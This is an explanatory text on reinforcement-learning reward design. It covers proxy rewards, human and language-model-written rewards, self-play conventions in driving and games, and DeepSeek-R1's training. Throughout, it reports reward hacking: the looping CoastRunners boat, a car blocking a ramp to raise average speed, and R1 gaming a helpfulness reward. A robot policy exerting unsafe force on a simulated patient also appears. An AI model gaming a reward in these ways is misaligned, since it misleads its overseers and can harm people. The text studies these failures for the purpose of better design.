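Fast training lets an engineer try many rewards, but the engineer still has to notice when a high score doesn't mean good behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a well-known example from CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect the aim of finishing.

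The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The points did change it, but OpenAI had not designed them to help a learner. It used the game's own score, as MuZero's developers did with Atari. The boat example therefore shows the risk of using a convenient measure as the reward, as well as the risk of adding bonuses. A reward for finishing position would have removed this loophole, though an untrained agent might rarely have finished the race.

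### When a better learner gets a worse result

The points were a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal because it is easier to compute or to learn from. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens to proxies as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a person with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and then scored them on the intended goal. The flaws were of three kinds, which the traffic task illustrates:

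- **Wrong weights.** The reward covers the right things but penalises one of them, such as sharp acceleration, too little.
- **Wrong measure.** Average speed stands in for journey time.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward counts speeds on only part of the road network.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The goal was short journeys, and the proxy reward was a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 travel at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp and never arrives, while the others travel at 30, the average across all 21 cars is 28.6.

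With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse at the intended goal, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. A designer who tested only small networks would have missed the problem. Longer training could also hurt performance on the intended goal. In Riverraid, agents trained on one proxy at first improved on the intended goal too, but then got worse.

A proxy can fail like this even when it usually agrees with the goal. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent exploited the difference between them. The correlation was weaker in trained agents than in agents near the start of training. This makes sense because training moves an agent towards whatever earns the most reward, including unusual situations where the proxy and the goal disagree.

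In Generals.io, shaping made less difference with more training. These experiments suggest that when a reward changes the goal, more training can instead make the result worse. So if computation keeps growing, as Sutton predicts, choosing the right reward becomes more important.

Some of the nine cases depend on whose goal counts. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" goal was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment if they could afford it.

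### Thirty experts and four numbers

Designers usually find their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

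The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' problem, in which an agent cannot eat while thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and aims to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

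A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise states the aim exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one of the participants added shaping anyway. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One of them chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
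| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy can be to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 per step. Eating earns 0.7 more per step, and the agent can eat for about ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, so a meal is worth about 7 extra points. In the hardest layout, the agent then has to walk nine steps back to the water while hungry and thirsty, earning 1.3 less per step than it would by drinking, for a total loss of about 12 points.

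Most participants (83%) said they chose reward values by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. Overlooking how rewards add up is the same mistake as in the bonus that kept the corridor learner moving back and forth.

The layout mattered too, with 25 of the 30 rewards correct when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 14 when they were in opposite corners. To deal with this kind of error, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had proposed an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer only considered grass and gravel, for example, the agent should be cautious about ice instead of assuming it is harmless because the reward doesn't mention it.

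#### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also asked whether a reward that works well for one learner also works well for another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one of the agents' settings and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

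They then tested 107 of the participants' rewards with four learning algorithms. The correlations in the rewards' performance between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best one simply rewarded the agent for not being hungry.

The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Of 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 had also tried one that worked clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. During training, a standard agent avoided hunger for about 28 of every 200 steps with one participant's rejected reward, compared with 0.2 steps with the reward that participant submitted.

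Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, though it isn't always a mistake. The researchers ignored the algorithm that each participant had chosen, and someone who needs only one working agent may reasonably fit the reward to it. Singh and colleagues' bird benefited from a reward that suited its lack of memory. A fitted reward causes problems when a team upgrades the learner but keeps the old reward, or uses that reward to compare two algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it.

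This was an hour's work on a toy problem with four numbers. Engineers with more time might do better, but they would also have more numbers to deal with.

### Rewards for driving

There is no agreed way to score driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, collisions, legality, fuel use, comfort and effects on other people among the things a reward might cover. It reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading venues.

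Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. They warn that shaping like this can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so the designer may notice only the faster learning.

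They propose eight checks, most of which a designer can do without training anything. One is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would. Nearly everyone would rather a car stayed at home than crashed. A reward that gives 1 point per metre and −100 for a crash fails this check, because a car that crashes after 300 metres gets 200 points and a car that stays at home gets none.

A designer can also calculate how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. With the same numbers, driving scores higher than staying at home as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 metres. This would immediately show the designer that the penalty was far too small.

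Most, and often all, of the published rewards failed the tests for unsafe shaping, ranking and risk. These rewards came from research projects, so the results may not apply to the ones that car companies use. Knox and colleagues also suggest using money as the unit of reward, which would at least make the designer state what a crash costs.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more general check that measures how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. It relies on the person's stated preferences reflecting what they really want.

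### Letting a language model write the reward

Participants in the study of 30 people tried about four rewards each. A computer can try dozens. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write and revise them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, but not any reward that people have already written for it.
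2. It writes a batch of rewards as short computer programs.
3. A separate policy trains on each reward.
4. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task's own measure, such as its success rate.
5. The language model receives the score and a summary of how each reward term changed during training, all as text. It then writes revised rewards, and the cycle repeats.

In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained with the worst never succeeded.

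According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards from Eureka and similar systems typically far surpass human-written ones. These systems test many rewards and keep the best, so the result doesn't show that a language model has better judgement than an expert. In the 2026 benchmark, a typical search trained 40 policies, one for each reward in five rounds of eight.

The benchmark also compares machine-written rewards with the ones supplied with the tasks, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average for four automatic methods was between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

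The machine-written rewards had a lot in common with the human ones, though the language model may have seen these public benchmarks during its training. Revising the rewards generally did not bring them closer to the human versions, and the closer ones did not produce better policies. A task can evidently have several good detailed rewards, and an expert's is just one of them.

#### Simple searches did well

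Later systems search in more elaborate ways. REvolve uses an evolutionary method that combines parts of successful rewards, and RF-Agent explores a tree of possible revisions. LIMEN, from 2026, also searches for the best information to give the learner, which automates another design choice that usually relies on human knowledge.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods. REvolve was usually the strongest, and the other five differed little. The researchers then tested 30 design choices from these and other systems, along with some of their own ideas. Only four clearly helped, all simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the results. The researchers also tried 24 combinations of such choices, which led to two new methods that ranked above all six.

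They call these results "two small bitter lessons". Search can beat a person at writing a reward, and also beat researchers' intuitions about how to organise the search.

### What goes wrong in machine-written rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied the mistakes in more detail. They used small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key or cross several rooms, and the only built-in reward comes at the end. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the extra rewards. Its two most common mistakes were:

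- **Flooding.** Small, frequent bonuses drown out the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It completed the task about 5% of the time.
- **Misreading the environment.** The program confuses the numbers that stand for different actions, for example, or looks for information that the environment doesn't provide.

To repair such mistakes, the researchers trained an agent briefly on each reward and ran automatic checks. If the agent earned a high reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the language model about possible reward hacking. If both numbers were very low, it warned that the bonuses might be too weak. The language model could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

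| Reward | Key, door and goal | Key in a corridor | Gap in lava | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% | 27.2% |
| Plus one machine-written attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Plus machine-written terms with repairs | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% | 23.3% |
| Plus hand-written terms | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% | 17.7% |

Extra reward terms helped a lot when the agent had to find and use a key, where a designer can easily name the intermediate steps. In the other two tasks, the agent did best without extra terms. A single machine-written reward was also unreliable. In a further test on the first task, Wang and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation in results came from which reward the language model happened to write, though the estimate is imprecise.

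It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement, because the repaired version also had a written list of common mistakes to avoid, which the single attempt lacked. When the researchers gave the language model only the scores between attempts, success in the corridor task fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. With the list added but no specific warnings, success was 70.7%. The list came from people, so human knowledge about reward design accounted for much of the improvement.

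A stricter test used three language models and gave both versions full instructions and the same list from the start. Repairs raised success in the corridor task from 84% to almost 100% with Claude Opus 5, but lowered it from 52% to 47% with Haiku. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Wang and colleagues also tried writing two rewards, keeping the better one and revising it from its scores alone. With the same amount of training, this did at least as well on average as the diagnosis. Similarly, on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks in the benchmark of automatic methods, it made little difference whether Eureka tried 16 rewards in one batch or over several rounds of feedback. Much of the gain seems to come from testing several rewards and discarding the bad ones.

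The automatic checks can also do harm if they don't suit the task. Wang and colleagues first used them on simulated running and hopping, which have a continuous score and no definition of success. The recorded success rate was always zero, so the program warned of reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The hopping agent scored 525 on average with the revised rewards, but 882 with the standard reward and the same total amount of training.

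### A detailed reward chosen by a simple measure

Automatic reward design partly satisfies both sides of the dispute. The learner still trains on a detailed reward, which often helps when success is rare. But a person no longer has to know which details will help, because a search can find them, much as Sutton would recommend. In the optimal reward problem, a person supplies F, the measure of success, and the system searches for R, the reward the learner trains on.

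F has to do less than the reward used in training. It only has to rank finished policies, so it doesn't need to guide a policy that is still learning, and it can work even if it is too slow to use at every step. REvolve, for example, had people compare videos of simulated driving.

A bad F still leads to bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that the scores in one benchmark for humanoid robots are poor measures of walking and crawling. Of 67 policies trained on machine-written rewards, nine reached at least 75% of the maximum score. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated all nine unnatural. They also wrote programs that scored about as well by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place.

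In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the main measure but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

A judge that watches the result doesn't necessarily solve this. Some systems use a model that can interpret images to rate each policy, but neither a model nor a person can see contact force in a video. When the two researchers rated how fully robots had completed their tasks, their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for the robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 for the tasks with patients. Somebody had to think of measuring the force to catch the dangerous scratching.

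## Learners that must work with people

Pressing too hard on a patient's arm harms them regardless of what they expect, but many other mistakes depend on people's expectations. Driving on the left, for example, is safe in Britain and dangerous in France, though the cars and roads are much the same. A learner trained only with copies of itself cannot find out which side people use.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

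Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass each other and both earn 1. Otherwise they block each other and both earn 0.

Suppose an agent trains with copies of itself and earns 1 when both keep to the same side. If the copies keep right with probability p, keeping right earns p on average and keeping left earns 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 0.5, but if chance raises p to 0.51, keeping right becomes slightly better and training pushes p up to 1. If chance lowers p slightly instead, training pushes it down to 0. About half of all training runs will therefore produce an agent that keeps left, and every run ends with a perfect score in training.

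The left-keeping agent earns 0 every time it drives among people who keep right. More self-play can't help, because the agent already earns the highest possible reward in self-play. Watching a single human driver would be enough to correct it.

Suppose the drivers are instead opponents, so that one earns 1 when they choose the same side and the other earns 1 when they don't. An agent that chooses either side with equal probability earns 0.5 on average whatever its opponent does, so it doesn't need to know anything about people's habits.

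In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. When cooperation matters, this guarantee disappears, even with unlimited computation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe both results in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their clearest example is language, since agents that invent a way to communicate will almost certainly not invent English.

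Cheaper computation, on which Sutton's argument depends, therefore can't solve this problem alone. Experience with people could, because an agent that met human drivers would soon be rewarded for keeping to their side of the road. But practice with people is slow, and crashes do too much harm to be a good way to learn a convention.

A partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to help get 8 points, but they get 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

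### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a network to imitate human play.

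One agent practised with this human model. Others learned through self-play or in a small population of learning agents. All received extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot, and these faded to zero during training. The agents therefore differed mainly in who they practised with.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games, including some in which people mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, its advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

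The difference was larger in simulation, where the partner was a second human model trained on the other recordings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people reduced the difference by learning the agents' habits as they played.

Some failures resembled the narrow road example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, so they stood waiting for soup at that pot while the person filled the other.

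The human model was also more erratic than a trained agent, so practising with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the model resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety can produce much of the benefit.

### Preparing for strangers without human data

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains several agents through self-play, saves copies of them along the way, and then trains a new agent to cooperate with all the copies. The early copies are clumsy partners, and agents from different runs may have different conventions. In the Overcooked kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained through self-play or with a model of human play, and people strongly preferred it as a partner.

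On the narrow road, practice with both left-keeping and right-keeping partners would teach an agent to watch which way the other car drifts and do the same. But if both drivers must choose at the same time, the agent has no chance to watch first and can't do better than 0.5 on average across such partners.

The practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play are also all trained to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where a person prefers to cook with tomatoes, although onion soup is the better strategy. The agent ignores this preference and adds onions, which produces worthless mixed soups. The paper's remedy is to add practice partners with preferences other than maximising the score. This requires the designer to think about what people might want besides points.

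Another approach trains partners to follow different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way beat people's average score of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) aims to have the agent adapt to its partner during play, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested.

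#### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Some agents that were trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not guess.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changes self-play to discourage such codes. During training, the method randomly swaps labels that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the colours, for one partner. A code that gives red a special meaning then fails, so the agents have to learn to cooperate without it. The resulting agents could play Hanabi with other AI systems and people.

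Suppose the drivers on the narrow road can also slow to a crawl, and two crawling drivers can squeeze past each other for a reward of 0.9. Ordinary self-play can settle on a side, which earns 1. Other-Play swaps the partner's left and right half the time, so always keeping right earns 0.5 on average and crawling is better. Two strangers trained with Other-Play would therefore both crawl and earn 0.9. But if a mismatch still earns 0, an agent that crawls would fail with a person who keeps right. Other-Play helps strangers coordinate when they have no shared convention, but it doesn't teach an agent the conventions people already have.

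Other-Play also needs someone to specify which labels are interchangeable. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that it also can't reliably choose between equally good but incompatible solutions. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that it solves the formal problem, but they concede that this research was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

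### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger test, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18. In the version without messages, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches that player's move, so allies have to guess each other's plans.

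In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games or reward shaping. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, averaging a score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. If both agents were equally good, the single agent would score about 14.3%. The "human-data program" below is SearchBot, a strong earlier program that relied on human games.

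| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Human-data program | 11.0% |
| Human-data program | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from that other run | The original DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human play, then used reinforcement learning | Human-data program | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The third and fourth rows are the strongest evidence that conventions were the problem. The two versions of DORA used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other, like agents that had learned to keep to opposite sides of the road.

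#### Staying close to human play

Starting with human games was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people. Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that such an agent became worse at predicting human moves as self-play continued. Their solution was to have each player maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected score given the other players' policies, and τ is a policy trained to imitate people. D is the KL divergence, as in AlphaStar's penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. AlphaStar's penalty was mainly there to help it explore; here the purpose is to fit in with people.

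For given expectations about the other players, the best policy chooses each move a with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the moves are equally good, the agent copies those percentages. If the rarer move is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses it 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. Human habits therefore decide between equally good moves, while a small λ lets the agent depart from them when it has something to gain.

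The agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values but mostly uses a very small λ itself. It therefore plans for fairly humanlike partners while playing more strongly than they do.

The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. These were the results, with ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games:

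| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, trained from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA's result is clearer, with a score close to the 14.3% expected of an average player. It could therefore play reasonably well with people, but it was much weaker than in the two-player game.

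### Driving without human drivers

The best evidence for self-play comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in less than ten days on eight GPUs. The policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian and never saw recordings of human driving, yet it set records on three driving benchmarks.

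On one benchmark, based on real traffic recorded by Waymo, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. The other cars followed routes that people had driven, but a formula controlled them, so this was not quite a test with human drivers. The policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in Apple's simulator, but there it controlled all the traffic.

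Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward "minimalistic", but it has nine terms:

- reaching waypoints and the destination
- a penalty for collisions
- a penalty for leaving the road
- a penalty for uncomfortable acceleration
- staying in the centre of the lane and driving in its designated direction
- moving forward
- a penalty for reversing
- a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light
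- a small penalty for each moment spent moving

The lane term specifies which side of the road the agent should use. Because the direction comes from the map, the same policy can drive in places with left-hand and right-hand traffic. Another term penalizes running a red light. People also limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because a learner that favors immediate reward might have accepted the penalty to avoid a longer wait. The results show that a system can drive well without recordings of human driving, but people had supplied some of the most important conventions.

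The training also used a varied population, rather like Fictitious Co-Play. Each agent had its own random weights for most reward terms, so some drove cautiously, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights. This variety may have mattered as much as the scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners for 100 billion steps with simple and complex rewards, and found that more training didn't close the gap between how they performed with copies of themselves and with other traffic.

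#### Conventions that nobody rewarded

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They left out any reward for giving way at the lines where side roads meet main roads, then created 63 situations in which two cars would collide unless one gave way.

No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, the opposite of the rule. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one of the 63 cases. The agents had learned to avoid each other without learning the human rule about who goes first. A person on the side road who expects the usual rule would wait, and a self-play agent on the main road might wait too.

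The policy was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crossing 39% of the time. When someone was already crossing, it drove in front of them 15% of the time.

Even the written rule about red lights had a loophole. The penalty applied only if a car crossed the stop line, which covered just the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined to this loophole. Most of the others occurred because the training simulator and the benchmark defined a violation differently.

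Their networks were about a tenth the size of Apple's and were trained on much less experience, so more training might fix some of these problems. It is less likely to teach a priority rule that doesn't affect the reward. The researchers suggest adding penalties, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly, so they also suggest using human data.

#### Sportsmanship as a penalty

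Racing makes it harder to leave out social rules, because breaking them can help a driver win. Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent Sony introduced in 2022, beat some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its basic reward was for progress around the track. With only that reward, an agent could benefit from knocking a rival out of the way, so the designers added penalties for collisions, including a separate one for hitting a car from behind.

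These penalties are hard to set. Racing etiquette is partly a matter of judgement, and two cars can touch without either driver doing anything unfair. The agent will push its way past other cars if the penalty is too small, and may never try to overtake if it is too large.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

On the narrow road, a single observation of a person would have been enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data an agent needs in more realistic traffic. The agent received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. As in Diplomacy, it also received a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated people.

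They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios where all the other road users replayed recorded human movements:

| Human driving data | Training method | Collisions where the agent was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.8% |
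| 30 minutes | Imitation | 12.5% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of data was far too little to teach an imitator to drive, but it improved an agent that had learned to drive through about 63 years of simulated experience. The data seems to have influenced how the agent drove more than its basic ability to drive.

Learning conventions may not explain all of the improvement. The agents without human data rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average compared with 64 for the others, and a designer might partly fix that with a speed limit or a different discount factor. The agents trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6%.

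Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Apple's nine reward terms as laborious and brittle. But they did not test the two approaches side by side, and their "no human data" agents still used starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

Other researchers object to the human penalty. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that staying close to recorded behaviour prevents self-play from exploring freely beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no human recordings, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards. In contrast, *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as a source of reward, because agents that only maximise a simple reward may behave in ways people can't predict.

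Tests with recorded traffic can't fully settle this disagreement. A recorded driver never slows down for an agent that hesitates, and sometimes rear-ends one that stops. Real drivers would adapt, as people did in the Overcooked kitchens, which might make an unfamiliar driving style less dangerous than it looks. But they would also sometimes misread what the agent was about to do, and recordings can't show how often.

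## Language models

Language models start with far more human data than any of these driving agents. DeepSeek trained the base model for its R1 series on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the results of then applying reinforcement learning to this model with a very simple reward.

DeepSeek trained its language model R1-Zero on problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. A program checked its maths answers against known solutions and ran its code against tests. DeepSeek's researchers gave the model no worked solutions to imitate because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it explored.

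On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Training did not specifically reward the model for checking its work, but words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often, though longer answers also leave more room for them.

### Learning from a group of answers

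DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and each one gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose that four answers are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and all of them have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, within limits on how much a single update can change.

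If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer. With a success rate of 15.6%, the chance is about 93%. AIME problems vary in difficulty, so the chance would differ between them. DeepSeek's model was rewarded only at the end, but it was clearly in a much better position than the Minecraft agent that could not collect a log, because a group of its attempts would usually include a correct answer.

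### What DeepSeek added for R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. It was also poor at following instructions. DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The base model imitated thousands of examples of reasoning. R1-Zero had written the originals. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
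2. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same automatic checks and a new reward for consistent language. This was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language.
3. The base model imitated about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were pieces of reasoning, mostly from the model produced by stage 2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for general requests.

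| | AIME 2024 | Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After stage 1, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. R1 eventually caught up on AIME, but R1-Zero stayed ahead on a Chinese maths olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). These results are weak evidence for the suspicion that human styles of reasoning hinder the model, because R1's training also used less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

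DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model. The reward kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. The company accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read. Like the penalties for an ugly gait in a walking robot, the language reward adds a preference that the model would not learn from a check on its final answer.

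General requests have no known answer to check a response against. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another of its language models to decide which response in each pair was better. A second reward model judged safety. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 because it found that using them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

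The large gain on open-ended requests in stage 4 calls for some caution for the same reason. A language model also scores the answers in AlpacaEval, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such models score highly.

### Marking each step

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Grading each step separately should give the model more precise feedback, much as a reward for progress does in the corridor.

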